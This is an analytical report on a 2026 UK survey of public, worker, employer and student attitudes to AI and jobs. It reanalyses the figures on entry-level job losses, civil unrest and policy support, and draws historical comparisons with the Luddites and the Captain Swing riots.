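Employers were divided over whether losing junior roles to AI would harm their ability to develop senior staff, with 48% concerned and 45% not. Concern rose with the size of the organisation, from 33% among small employers to 44% among medium ones, 57% among large ones and 62% among those with a thousand staff or more. A likely reason is that big organisations recruit juniors in groups and promote from within, while a firm of 20 people can hire someone with experience when it needs to.

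The small firms may be too relaxed. If large firms cut the junior roles in which people gain experience, small firms would eventually have fewer experienced people to hire, even if they made no cuts themselves. Each employer can save money by taking on fewer juniors and recruiting seniors from elsewhere, but this stops working if most employers do it. Junior jobs seem likely to go first. Among the employers who told the CIPD in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce, 62% thought the losses would most likely be in clerical, junior managerial, professional or administrative roles.

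## University students: more hopeful and more alarmed

University students use AI more than workers do, and they think better of it than the public does. Of the 1,000 students Opinium surveyed, 77% use AI at least a few times a month, compared with 46% of workers, and 27% use it daily or almost daily, compared with 15% of workers. More students agree than disagree that AI is positive for humanity (43% to 32%), while more of the public disagree than agree (39% to 24%). Students are also twice as likely as the public to be excited about new job opportunities from AI (56% compared with 28%).

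Yet press coverage made students sound gloomier than everyone else. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) described them as more worried than others about the economy, and Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) called them "the most pessimistic". That phrase comes from King's College London's press release, which applied it to a single question. On that question, 56% of students, compared with 50% of the public, think that if AI leads to widespread job losses, the result will be worse than a normal recession. When Opinium asked directly about worry, 68% of students and 69% of the public said they were worried.

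### The effect of "don't know" answers

Students were much less likely than the public to answer "don't know", as they were on the question about unrest, so they can look both more optimistic and more pessimistic.

When asked whether AI will destroy far more jobs than it creates, 26% of the public and 12% of students gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 77% of the public and about 63% of students (55 ÷ 88) expect widespread unemployment. Excluding people with no opinion widens the gap between the two groups from two points to about 14, with students clearly more optimistic.

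Students are more likely than the public to expect something worse than a normal recession (56% against 50%), but fewer of them said they didn't know (11% against 25%). Among those who gave an answer, 63% of students and 67% of the public expect something worse, a four-point difference that chance could explain.

The same thing happens with two other gloomy statements.

| Gloomy answer | Public, all | Students, all | Public, with an opinion | Students, with an opinion |
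|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 55% | 77% | 63% |
| Job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 56% | 67% | 63% |
| AI will make the job market much tougher for current students | 55% | 60% | 65% | 62% |
| AI will make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable | 52% | 63% | 69% | 68% |

Leaving out undecided people assumes that, if pressed, they would answer like everyone else. The result on job creation doesn't depend much on that assumption. The public's figure would fall to the students' 63% only if fewer than a quarter of the undecided public chose the pessimistic statement (6 ÷ 26). The recession result depends on it more, because students would remain the more pessimistic group only if fewer than about half of the undecided public chose "worse" (13 ÷ 25).

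Students are still more optimistic than the public when only people who expressed a view are counted. Among people with an opinion, 56% of students and 37% of the public agree that new jobs will make up for those lost. Among people who took a side on whether AI is positive for humanity, 57% of students and 38% of the public say it is.

### Where students are more alarmed

Students are more pessimistic than the public about entry-level jobs. Sixty-two percent of students expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 44% of the public. Don't-knows can't explain this gap, because the results for this question include none. Students are also nearly twice as likely as the public to name AI as the main cause of the fall in entry-level vacancies (19% compared with 10%). A third of students expect civil unrest.

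Most students (60%) agree that AI will have made the job market much tougher by the time current students graduate, while 14% disagree. But students are less likely than the public (37% compared with 45%) to think AI will leave young people worse off than their parents' generation in finding and keeping a job.

Other British surveys found a similar mixture of hope and alarm. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. It found that 95% used AI in some way. When asked how AI had affected their student experience, 49% said it had improved it, 16% said it had made it worse and 35% saw no significant effect. Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and AI study tools, sponsored the survey, but the results are not especially favourable to AI. Some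 students complained that they had stopped thinking for themselves, and others feared for their careers.

The careers service Prospects asked 4,990 people more directly about jobs for Prospects Luminate's *Early Careers Survey 2026* (2026). Respondents included school pupils and graduates as well as university students. Overall, 35% thought AI had reduced their career opportunities and 16% that it had increased them. Even so, 46% were positive about their career prospects and 19% were negative.

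### Male and female students

Male students are much more positive about AI than female students. The gap also exists among the general public, but the difference between students and non-students is larger.

| Answer | Male students | Female students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 52% | 38% | 30% | 18% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 58% | 39% | 33% | 23% |
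| AI will improve my life | 57% | 40% | 32% | 22% |
| AI makes my own thinking better | 41% | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| AI makes my own thinking worse | 28% | 46% | 23% | 31% |

The press release and the text beside the chart report that 39% of female students call AI positive for humanity, but that is their figure for the UK; King's College London swapped the two. In her June talk, Simperl said that six in ten male students think AI is good for humanity, which better fits their answer about the UK. These slips don't change the overall picture. The gap between the sexes on humanity is 14 points, and if about half of the students were men, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6.

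Female students are more positive about AI than men in the general public. Among students, 51% of women and 60% of men expect it to improve their work. Someone can expect this and still think AI is making their own thinking worse, since a tool can improve an essay while its author learns less from writing it.

Students are also more willing than most people to see this harm in themselves. The gap between the shares who see it in others and in themselves is 33 points among the public, but 13 points among female students (59% and 46%) and 8 points among male students (36% and 28%). More students than workers say they have deliberately done a task without AI to keep a skill (55% and 41%).

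These answers don't measure how well anyone thinks. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients, some with an AI tool and some with feedback from lecturers. Those who had the tool but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident. The men who say AI improves their thinking could be similarly overconfident, or the women could be underrating themselves.

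Experience with AI and choice of subject might explain some of the gap between the sexes. In the HEPI survey, men were 12 points more likely than women to have used AI at school. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the most experience of it, while arts and humanities students were more sceptical of its usefulness. More men than women study computing and engineering. King's published no results by subject, so nobody outside the project can compare men and women on the same course.

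### Possible reasons for the mixture

One possible reason is that students know AI better. Regular users see what it can do, including work that junior staff are paid for, which could make them both more enthusiastic and more worried about entry-level jobs. They also see its mistakes: 85% of students who use AI had found problems in its output, compared with 65% of workers who use it. The problems students found most often were factual errors (37%). Graduate workers are similarly excited about AI and worried about their own jobs. But people who like AI probably choose to use it more, and a single survey can't show whether the enthusiasm or the use came first.

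Students also have more to gain or lose than a worker of 50, because a new technology can open up careers before they have chosen one, and it can eliminate the first jobs they were counting on.

Youth alone doesn't explain the students' optimism. Among the public, 28% are excited about new job opportunities, compared with 46% of people aged 16–29 and 56% of students. The sample of young people includes some students, so the share among young people who aren't studying is probably below 46%.

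Students were more likely than the public to agree with both hopeful and gloomy statements, which may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. For example, half of students agreed that AI will lead to more efficient use of natural resources, compared with 30% of the public. Excluding don't-knows, the figures are 55% and 45%, which halves the gap, and the tendency to agree could explain some of what remains.

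The sample could also have affected the results. Opinium did not weight the students by subject or university, so if too many of them were studying computing, the weighting would not have corrected for it.

All of these explanations are plausible, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which are correct. King's could test the first by comparing students who use AI daily with students of the same sex and age group who rarely use it.

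### Would they choose the same degree?

Opinium asked 982 students to imagine choosing their first degree again while "thinking about the growing use of artificial intelligence". Of these, 48% would choose the same degree, 30% would choose a different one, 12% would not go to university and 9% didn't know.

Opinium put the same question to 898 graduates and got almost the same answers as from students, with 28% saying they would choose a different degree and 13% saying they would not go to university. Many of these graduates must have left university long before ChatGPT, and plenty of people regret their choice of subject for reasons unrelated to AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI has made three in ten students regret theirs.

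The *Student Academic Experience Survey 2026* (Neves, Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which didn't mention AI, found somewhat less regret among the 10,065 full-time undergraduates it surveyed between January and April. Two-thirds were happy with their course and institution and would change nothing, according to HEPI (2026), which published the survey with the charity Advance HE. In the King's survey, 53% of students with an opinion would choose the same degree (48 ÷ 91). Thinking about AI may explain some of the difference, but the questions and samples also differed, and Wonkhe, a higher education website, warns that the make-up of the larger survey's sample changed sharply this year. King's could test whether mentioning AI affects the answers by asking half of its next student sample the same question without mentioning it.

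School leavers have not turned away from university so far. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) reports that more people applied in 2025 than in either of the two previous years, and only 0.25% fewer than at the 2022 peak, although population changes and the pandemic also affect these numbers. King's College London's *Students not yet dissuaded by AI exposure in choice of degree subject*, published in September, reports that applications have risen for subjects heavily exposed to AI, even as entry-level openings in those fields begin to decline. These applicants are mostly younger than the students in the survey, so they could still regret their choices later.

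Prospects Luminate's *AI and Early Careers* (2026) reports a survey of 710 users of the Prospects website, half of them university students, in which 13% had changed their career plans because of AI. That was up from 10% a year earlier, according to Prospects Luminate's *AI early career fears rise* (2026), and another 34% were considering a change. Would-be translators mostly moved to other fields, while many people aiming for technology or business stayed in those fields and looked for work involving AI.

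In the King's survey, a narrow majority of current students (54%) agreed that university is still the best route to a successful career, while 50% agreed that AI has made the cost and debt of a degree harder to justify. Students were evenly split on whether young people should prioritise graduate or vocational careers, at 43% each.

### What universities can do and what they are doing

Among students, 60% think educational institutions can prepare students for a job market shaped by AI, but only 36% say their own is preparing them well. King's highlights this 24-point gap, and Duffy cites it as a sign that there is much more to do. Much of the gap comes from the answer options the survey gave students.

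| | Positive | Neither well nor badly | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can institutions prepare students? | 60% | not offered | 32% | 8% |
| Is your own preparing you? | 36% | 31% | 26% | 7% |

Among all students, 60% said institutions can prepare students and 36% said their own is doing so well, but only the second question had a middle answer, which nearly a third chose. Among those who took a side on each question, the figures are 65% (60 ÷ 92) and 58% (36 ÷ 62), which reduces the gap from 24 points to 7. Students who chose the middle answer may well be dissatisfied, but they did not say so, and more students rated their preparation good than bad.

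Stephenson and Armstrong found a similar shortfall using different questions. In their survey, 68% of students said being able to use generative AI effectively is essential to thrive today, while 48% said their teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. Arts and humanities students were the least likely to feel they were getting this help.

Universities also give students mixed messages about using AI. In the King's survey, 33% of students said their university encourages them to use it, 35% said it discourages them and 26% had received no clear guidance. In the HEPI survey, 37% agreed that their institution encourages AI use and 36% disagreed. A university can reasonably ban AI in one assignment and require it in another, but students need to know which rule applies. In the Prospects survey, people in education asked for practical training in AI, up-to-date information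 about its effects on particular industries, and clearer advice on where employers will still need human strengths.

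## Civil unrest: what one in five said, and what is known about job loss and unrest

In the survey, 22% of the public chose the statement that AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest. Another 31% expected job losses but not fast enough to cause unrest, 16% expected new jobs to come fast enough for society to adapt, and 31% didn't know.

| Group | Jobs lost so fast it causes unrest | Jobs lost, but not that fast | New jobs come fast enough | Don't know | Unrest, leaving out don't-knows |
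|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 22% | 31% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| Young people | 28% | 34% | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| University students | 34% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 38% |
| Workers | 23% | 32% | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| Employers | 10% | 44% | 35% | 10% | 11% |

Leaving out the don't-knows halves the 12-point gap between students and the public. For the public to match the students' 38%, about half of the undecided (16 ÷ 31) would have to choose unrest when pressed, but only a third of the people with an opinion chose it. Students are therefore probably a little more inclined to expect unrest, though being a student may explain little of the difference. The figure for everyone aged 16–29 is 35%, close enough to the figures for students and the public that chance could explain the differences.

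The gap between employers and the public widens from 12 points to 21 when "don't know" answers are left out, because few employers gave that answer.

King's College London writes in its press release that one in five "go further" than the 57% who expect widespread unemployment. The two figures come from separate questions, and the university hasn't published how many people gave both answers. Since 22% chose unrest, at least 35% of the public (57 − 22) expect widespread unemployment but didn't choose unrest. Most people who expect widespread unemployment therefore either don't expect unrest or aren't sure about it.

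### What "civil unrest" could mean

Opinium did not define civil unrest, so some respondents may have pictured burning cars and others a march through London. Some researchers define it broadly. In *Austerity and anarchy*, a study of European countries, Ponticelli and Voth count a peaceful anti-government demonstration by 100 people as one incident, just like a riot or an attempted coup. Some unrest over AI is close to certain by that standard, but it is a much bolder prediction if unrest means something like the riots in English towns in the summer of 2024.

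The question also gives no time frame, unlike the question about entry-level jobs, which covered the next five years. A person who expects riots in 2028 and a person who expects them in 2060 would choose the same answer.

The only cause of unrest in the three statements is the speed of job losses. None of them fits someone who expects unrest after slow job losses, either because people lose patience after years without decent work or because a few investors take most of the profits. The statements also run from worst to best, so some people may have chosen one based on how pessimistic they felt in general. The 22% who chose the worst outcome is close to the 28% who were "very worried" about the economic impact of job losses.

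People who expect unrest do not necessarily support it. A shopkeeper who dreads riots and a student who would happily join a march could have given the same answer.

In the next wave, Opinium could ask separately how likely large demonstrations, strikes and riots over AI are within five years. It could also ask how likely riots are for any other reason, to measure how many people expect them whatever happens with AI. Many people may, because Britain has had serious riots twice since 2010.

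### How the press reported it

The Independent's headline *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* (2026) is right about unemployment but misreports the finding on unrest, which fewer than a quarter of people expected. The summary under the headline gives both figures correctly.

King's College London put unrest in the headline of one of its announcements, with the correct figure. The title of its main press release, which says the public has more fear than hope, is more representative. An equally accurate headline would have been that people who expect AI not to cause unrest outnumber those who expect it to by two to one, since 47% of the public chose one of the two calmer statements.

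### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The best-known British revolt against machines began in Nottingham in 1811. Textile workers who called themselves Luddites, after a legendary weaver named Ned Ludd, broke machines in organised raids. The movement spread to Yorkshire and the north-west, and by 1816 the authorities had suppressed it with soldiers, executions and transportation to penal colonies. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), recounts an earlier episode in London, where many people thought millers had burned down the city's first steam-powered mill because they feared for their trade.

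The Luddites also objected to low pay, child labour and the poor quality of machine-made goods, so their revolt is weak evidence about whether unemployment causes unrest. It looks more like a violent dispute over the terms on which employers could use machines. Today's nearest equivalent of a Luddite might be an illustrator or translator whose clients now pay them less to correct AI output.

The Captain Swing riots of 1830 are a better test, because economists have measured how much the machines contributed to the unrest. Before mechanisation, threshing (beating grain loose from its husk) provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker do about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times. The riots started in Kent in August and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and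 attacks on the authorities. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and by reading farming surveys from the period. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, 26.1% of those where they found at least one machine had a riot, compared with 13.6% of those where they found none.

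This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth got round this by using the soil:

1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat.
2. Farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with a lot of clay had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to the mood of the labourers.
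3. A parish entirely on heavy clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots.
4. If clay affected riots only by keeping machines away, each recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

That number is startling, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is too high as an estimate for a single machine because the newspapers and surveys missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of those parishes. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

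The method works only if clay affected unrest through the machines and in no other way. Caprettini and Voth checked that parishes with more clay were similar to other parishes in population density, spending on poor relief, share of farm workers and unrest before 1830. Wheat country may still have differed in some way they couldn't measure, but the case that the machines helped cause the riots is strong.

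The machines were far from the only cause. About nine in ten of the parishes with riots had no recorded machine, though missing records must explain some of this. Riots were also more common close to the village where they had begun. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. In 1830 the harvest had been poor, landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers kept animals, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived.

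Recent English riots fit the comparison too. The 2011 riots began after police shot a man in London, and the 2024 riots began after the murder of three girls in Southport and false claims about the attacker. Neither began with job losses. If AI contributes to riots in Britain, it may do so by making people poorer and angrier, and the event that triggers the riots could be unrelated to technology.

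### How far 1830 applies to AI

The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had another way to earn a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, it was a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller groups and they had to rely on simple correlations.

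A labourer could escape the threshing machine by moving to a factory town, but moving to Leeds wouldn't help a payroll clerk escape AI, because employers there can buy the same software. The clerk would have to change occupation, so the modern equivalent of a nearby factory is a supply of decently paid jobs that AI can't do. Optimists and pessimists about employment disagree about whether there will be enough of these jobs.

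Other differences make riots less likely now. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines took away most of their winter earnings within a few decades. In the Tony Blair Institute's main scenario, redundancies caused by AI peak at close to 100,000 a year, about 0.3% of workers. Labourers in 1830 also couldn't vote, and the system of poor relief was under strain. Office workers who lose their jobs today can vote and claim benefits, and many have savings or a partner who earns.

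Caprettini and Voth similarly contrast the threshing machine with the technologies that replaced telephone operators and secretaries. Those technologies spread fairly gradually, affected a small part of the workforce and often created skilled work, whereas the threshing machine needed only horses, women and boys to run it. They say technological unemployment has rarely caused unrest so far, but that "such tranquility is not inevitable". AI would be more like the threshing machine if it eliminated half of entry-level office jobs within five years, as Amodei warned in 2025 that it could, and if few new jobs appeared.

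The unemployment rate would have given little warning of the riots in 1830. Figures from 1834 put winter unemployment at about 7.6% in parishes with machines and 5.5% elsewhere. That difference looks too small to have doubled the share of parishes with riots. Machines probably also reduced the earnings of labourers who still had some work. Pay and hours in jobs exposed to AI are therefore worth tracking, along with redundancies, for signs of unrest.

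Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the riots to the political reforms of the following years. In an earlier draft, *Rage Against the Machines*, they also reported that people in areas with riots were slower to adopt new technology and take out patents for decades afterwards. That result is missing from the abstract and conclusions of the published version, so it deserves less trust than the rest.

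### Unemployment, spending cuts and protest

In 2013, 26.3 million Europeans were unemployed, and youth unemployment in Spain stood at 56%. DW's *Social unrest study* (2013) quotes the Spanish economist Miguel Angel Malo, who had co-written a paper on unrest for the International Labour Organization, as saying that the danger of unrest grows when unemployment is that high and "poverty and welfare protection become worse". Youth unemployment in Britain was far lower in early 2026, at 16.1%, even after its recent rise.

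Evidence from a longer period suggests Malo was right to mention welfare. Ponticelli and Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008, using reports in the *New York Times*. In years when government spending was rising, a country had fewer than 1.4 incidents on average. Moderate spending cuts made no difference. When cuts exceeded 3% of GDP, the average was 2.7 incidents, and when they reached 5% it was about 4. Tax rises had little effect.

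A weak economy mattered less than spending cuts. For a country of 10 million people whose economy shrinks by 2%, their model predicts about 0.1 incidents of unrest a year if the government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and about 0.7 if it cuts spending by 10%. If the cuts stay at 1% and the economy shrinks by 10%, the model predicts about 0.3. For the years after 1970, they could also account for changes in unemployment, and the link between spending cuts and unrest remained.

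Governments may avoid budget cuts when they fear unrest, which would make cuts look safer than they are. To account for this, Ponticelli and Voth looked at cuts that a country seemed to have copied from its neighbours, and the estimated effect was about ten times as large. Both estimates link cuts to more unrest, but the larger one is less certain because neighbours' decisions predict a country's own only moderately well.

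AI could lead to spending cuts by reducing tax revenue and increasing welfare costs. In a lecture on 30 November, Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former cabinet minister, cited estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, reduce tax revenue by up to £50 billion and add up to £20 billion to welfare spending (Jones, 2026, *A modern Britain*). The upper estimates add up to £70 billion, a little over 2% of Britain's GDP of about £3 trillion. Even if the government covered the whole sum by cutting spending in a single year, the cut would be smaller than those that Ponticelli and Voth found to be associated with much more unrest. The government could also raise taxes or borrow, though borrowing would be harder than it used to be because government debt is already 96% of GDP.

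Benefits also matter because they can replace some of the wages people lose, which lets them keep paying their bills. The same number of redundancies might therefore lead to protests in one country and not in another. McDade (2022) points out that research linking protest to "bad economic times" is unclear about what those are, and looks to social insurance for an answer.

### Who protests, and against whom

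People who lose their jobs are not necessarily the ones who protest. Unemployed people were no more likely than employed people to have taken part in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, according to *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest?*, which draws on several surveys. Many commentators blamed unemployment for the uprisings, and high unemployment could still have contributed by angering people with jobs, such as the parents of unemployed graduates. In Britain, half of parents with children under 30 are worried about AI's effect on their child's career, so anger over lost jobs could spread well beyond the people who lose them.

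Pessimism about the economy may not lead to protest either. *COVID-19 and the Forces behind Social Unrest* (2021), a discussion paper on the United States later published in the journal *PLOS One*, combines survey answers with records of protests, deaths and unemployment. Unemployment and deaths during the pandemic increased emotional stress and lowered people's confidence in the economy. Stress was associated with more political protests, especially in places that were struggling economically and politically divided, but the study found no such link for views of the economy. This result may not apply elsewhere, because the pandemic was unusual and huge American protests in 2020 were about police violence. If it does, the share of Britons worried about the economic impact of AI job losses (69%) is a poor guide to how many might protest.

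Protesters also need someone to protest against. They seem to react to decisions that someone has announced and could still reverse. In November 1995 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented a plan for spending cuts to parliament, and strikes and demonstrations followed within weeks. The same happened in Italy in 1994, even though the cuts were not due until the following year. By contrast, Ponticelli and Voth found no link between unrest in one year and how badly the economy did in the next.

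Job losses from AI mostly happen without a single date or a minister to protest against, because thousands of employers make separate decisions and many just advertise fewer junior jobs. The civil service would be an exception, since ministers would be responsible for any large cuts and the workforce has strong unions. According to an opinion article on PoliticsHome, the government has suggested that AI could automate 62% of the work of the most junior civil servants. The article argues that if AI is an industrial revolution in a decade, as ministers have described it, Britain should expect a backlash like that of the Luddites.

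Job loss can also lead to crime that has no political aim. In European countries, higher unemployment increases crimes committed for money, and men with little education account for about 65% of the effect, according to *Crime and Unemployment*. This result probably doesn't apply well to job losses from AI, because the office workers most exposed to AI tend to be better educated. It would apply better if displaced graduates took jobs that less educated people would otherwise have had.

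### Votes instead of riots

In rich democracies, the political effects of automation have so far been clearer in election results than in unrest. The economists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that nationalist and radical-right parties gained support in the parts of Western Europe most exposed to industrial robots. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential election was higher where industry had adopted more robots. Displaced workers and their neighbours seem to express their anger by voting, but neither study covered disorder, so the findings do not show that people vote instead of rioting.

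By contrast, Ponticelli and Voth find more unrest after spending cuts, but cite research showing that governments typically don't lose votes after making them. Cuts often anger particular groups, such as public sector workers, who can organise a strike but can't swing an election. If AI mainly hurt one well-organised profession, strikes would be more likely than a change in how the country votes.

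Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers in particular towns, while AI affects office workers, many of them graduates in large cities who vote differently from factory workers. These office workers might turn to a left-wing party or a new one. In the TUC's 2025 survey, Labour, Conservative and Reform UK voters were about equally likely to be concerned about AI's impact on their own jobs, so no party is the obvious choice for voters with this concern.

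American opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, also crosses party lines. Byrne says it grew rapidly during the summer of 2026, with politicians from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, calling for a halt to new building. He compares it to the hostility towards early steam mills. But people can object to a data centre's noise or its use of electricity and water without fearing for their jobs. Opponents have also so far acted through ordinary politics, by persuading officials to stop construction. Their campaign is better evidence that AI can become unpopular enough to change policy than that AI will cause riots.

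### What British politicians have warned of

Few British politicians have gone as far as the 22%. Jones has come closest, and he has warned mainly of political consequences. In June 2026, while he was still Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, he told a business dinner that AI was partly responsible for youth unemployment and could eventually damage the economy, according to Guido Fawkes (2026), a right-wing political blog that was mocking him. He said that most of the work he had done as a trainee solicitor could now be done much better.

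By September Jones had left the cabinet. IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reports his warning of a "populist backlash" if AI eliminates jobs faster than new ones appear, since tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits. In his November lecture he compared the risk to Britain's deindustrialisation and the "deep social scarring" that followed. He also worried that voters would decide mainstream parties had never had a long-term plan.

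The comparison with deindustrialisation is useful because that period had both riots and slower damage. Unemployment passed three million in the early 1980s. Several English cities had riots in 1981, in which anger at the police played a large part, and the miners' strike of 1984–85 involved violent clashes. The disorder ended, but some former mining towns had high rates of worklessness for decades. If AI follows that pattern, the lasting harm would be long-term worklessness, which rarely makes the news and which a survey question about civil unrest would not measure.

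Other warnings have been milder or less specific. On 16 April, the day Opinium began its interviews, the centre-left think tank IPPR (2026) said a "techlash" could limit the government's options unless it shared the benefits of AI with the public. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has warned of mass unemployment if governments and companies don't step in, according to Digital Watch's *UK minister signals interest in universal basic income*. In *Prepare or decline*, the Labour MP Liz Kendall (2026) calls AI's effect on jobs arguably a more immediate concern than the existential risks that have dominated recent debate. She expects some jobs to disappear and wants every government department to have a named AI minister.

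Ministers have sounded more hopeful. In October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). In late August the MP Afzal Khan had asked the Department for Work and Pensions what it was doing about the risk that AI would displace workers. Andrew Western's reply of 8 September, published in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), did not mention unrest. He called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and listed free training for adults, courses for 400,000 young people and a new AI Economics Institute, whose research should help the government respond to "labour market shocks".

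The government wants companies to invest in AI, so it has little to gain from talking about riots. Jones, a former minister who is calling for a long-term plan, has an interest in describing what could happen without one. Neither Jones's warnings nor the ministers' optimism adds much to the evidence on how likely unrest is. The likelihood depends more on how quickly jobs are lost, what other work is available and how well benefits replace lost wages.

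## Who will gain, and what the public wants done

When Opinium asked who would get AI's economic benefits, 65% of the public chose wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% thought the benefits would be shared fairly across society, and 6% thought they would go mainly to workers whose productivity improves.

| Group | Mainly wealthy investors and large companies | Shared fairly | Mainly more productive workers | Don't know | Wealthy investors and large companies, leaving out don't-knows |
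|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 65% | 7% | 6% | 22% | 83% |
| Young people | 55% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 71% |
| University students | 57% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 64% |
| Workers | 64% | 8% | 8% | 19% | 79% |
| Employers | 58% | 18% | 17% | 7% | 62% |

Most employers agree with the public, perhaps because 62% of the employers in the sample run organisations with fewer than 250 staff. To most of them, "large companies" probably means other firms, including the ones that sell them AI.

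The answer options left out customers, who gain when AI lowers prices, and the government, which collects tax on higher profits. The question also assumed that AI will produce benefits, so people who doubt that had to pick an option anyway or say "don't know". Still, the public's guess is reasonable. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes an early stage of AI in which people who own capital, such as shares and machinery, receive a growing share of income as workers' share shrinks.

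Most of the public (59%) also expect companies to spend their savings from AI on more AI instead of new staff, and 51% agreed that AI will lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society", while 21% disagreed. King's College London stresses that employers (60%) and students (59%) were more likely than the public to agree about inequality and polarisation. That is only because fewer of them answered "don't know". Among people with an opinion, 71% of the public agreed, compared with 66% of both employers and students.

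### Five policies and their costs

Opinium tested five policies with forced-choice questions, pairing each one with an alternative. Three of the pairs state a cost on both sides.

| Policy | Its stated cost | Alternative | Its stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely to minimise unintended harm | Slower development and innovation | Let them develop AI as fast as possible | Unintended harm |
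| Protect jobs and working conditions | Slower AI adoption and weaker growth | Encourage businesses to adopt AI | Some jobs lost or changed |
| Guarantee government retraining and support for displaced workers | None | Leave it mainly to individuals to keep their skills up to date | None |
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI, to fund retraining | Slower AI adoption | Let companies adopt AI without extra taxes | Some workers lose out |
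| Give workers higher pay if AI makes them more productive | None | Let employers keep the financial gains | None |

More of the public chose the policy than the alternative in every pair, by about two to one or more.

| Policy | Public: for | Public: against | Public: don't know | Employers: for | Employers: against | Public for, leaving out don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close regulation | 66% | 13% | 21% | 66% | 29% | 84% |
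| Protecting jobs | 53% | 22% | 25% | 48% | 47% | 71% |
| Guaranteed retraining | 53% | 27% | 20% | 51% | 43% | 66% |
| Tax on replacing workers | 53% | 21% | 26% | 49% | 43% | 72% |
| Higher pay | 58% | 16% | 25% | 58% | 36% | 77% |

Three of these policies each have 53% public support, which is barely a majority given a margin of error of about 2 points. (The heading of the slide on protecting jobs gives 55%, but its chart shows 53%.) Employers were split on protecting jobs. They favoured the tax by six points, but that lead could also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 8 points. The King's College London press release reports that "majorities across all groups" back the tax, but support among employers was 49%, just short of a majority.

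Students were more likely than the public to favour letting businesses adopt AI at the expense of some jobs (39% to 22%), but half of students still preferred to protect jobs. Among the public, 58% thought workers should get higher pay if AI makes them more productive, but only 6% expected those workers to benefit most.

### How the wording affects support

Opinium's questions mentioned the drawbacks of protecting jobs, which makes them more useful to a government than simply asking people whether they want jobs protected, since almost everyone would say yes to that. But mentioning a drawback tests support only if people mind it, and 48% of the public would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. To many of them, slower adoption probably sounds like a benefit. Weaker economic growth is a more serious drawback, but it is abstract, and Opinium did not say how much weaker growth would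 be. Some people might have changed their minds if the question had mentioned smaller pay rises.

Support for a policy also depended on the alternative offered. Guaranteed retraining had no stated cost, yet among people with an opinion it was the least popular of the five policies, behind the tax to pay for retraining. This is probably because rejecting the tax meant accepting that some workers would lose out, while rejecting the guarantee only meant agreeing that individuals should mainly keep their own skills up to date, which sounds like sensible advice.

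King's could measure these effects by splitting its next sample, as it did for the question about thinking skills, and telling only half the respondents what each policy would cost.

The choices also leave out some obvious possibilities:

- **Regulation:** Opinium didn't say what "unintended harm" meant. People may have been thinking of scams or fake news, which worry more Britons than job losses do, so the 66% shouldn't be read as support for regulation to protect jobs.
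- **Retraining:** respondents could give responsibility to the government or to individuals, but not to employers. On a separate question about who should mainly prepare young people for a changing job market, with up to two answers allowed, 34% of the public chose the government, 13% AI companies and 12% employers.
- **Tax:** the government could also pay for retraining out of general taxation, or by taxing the companies that develop AI.
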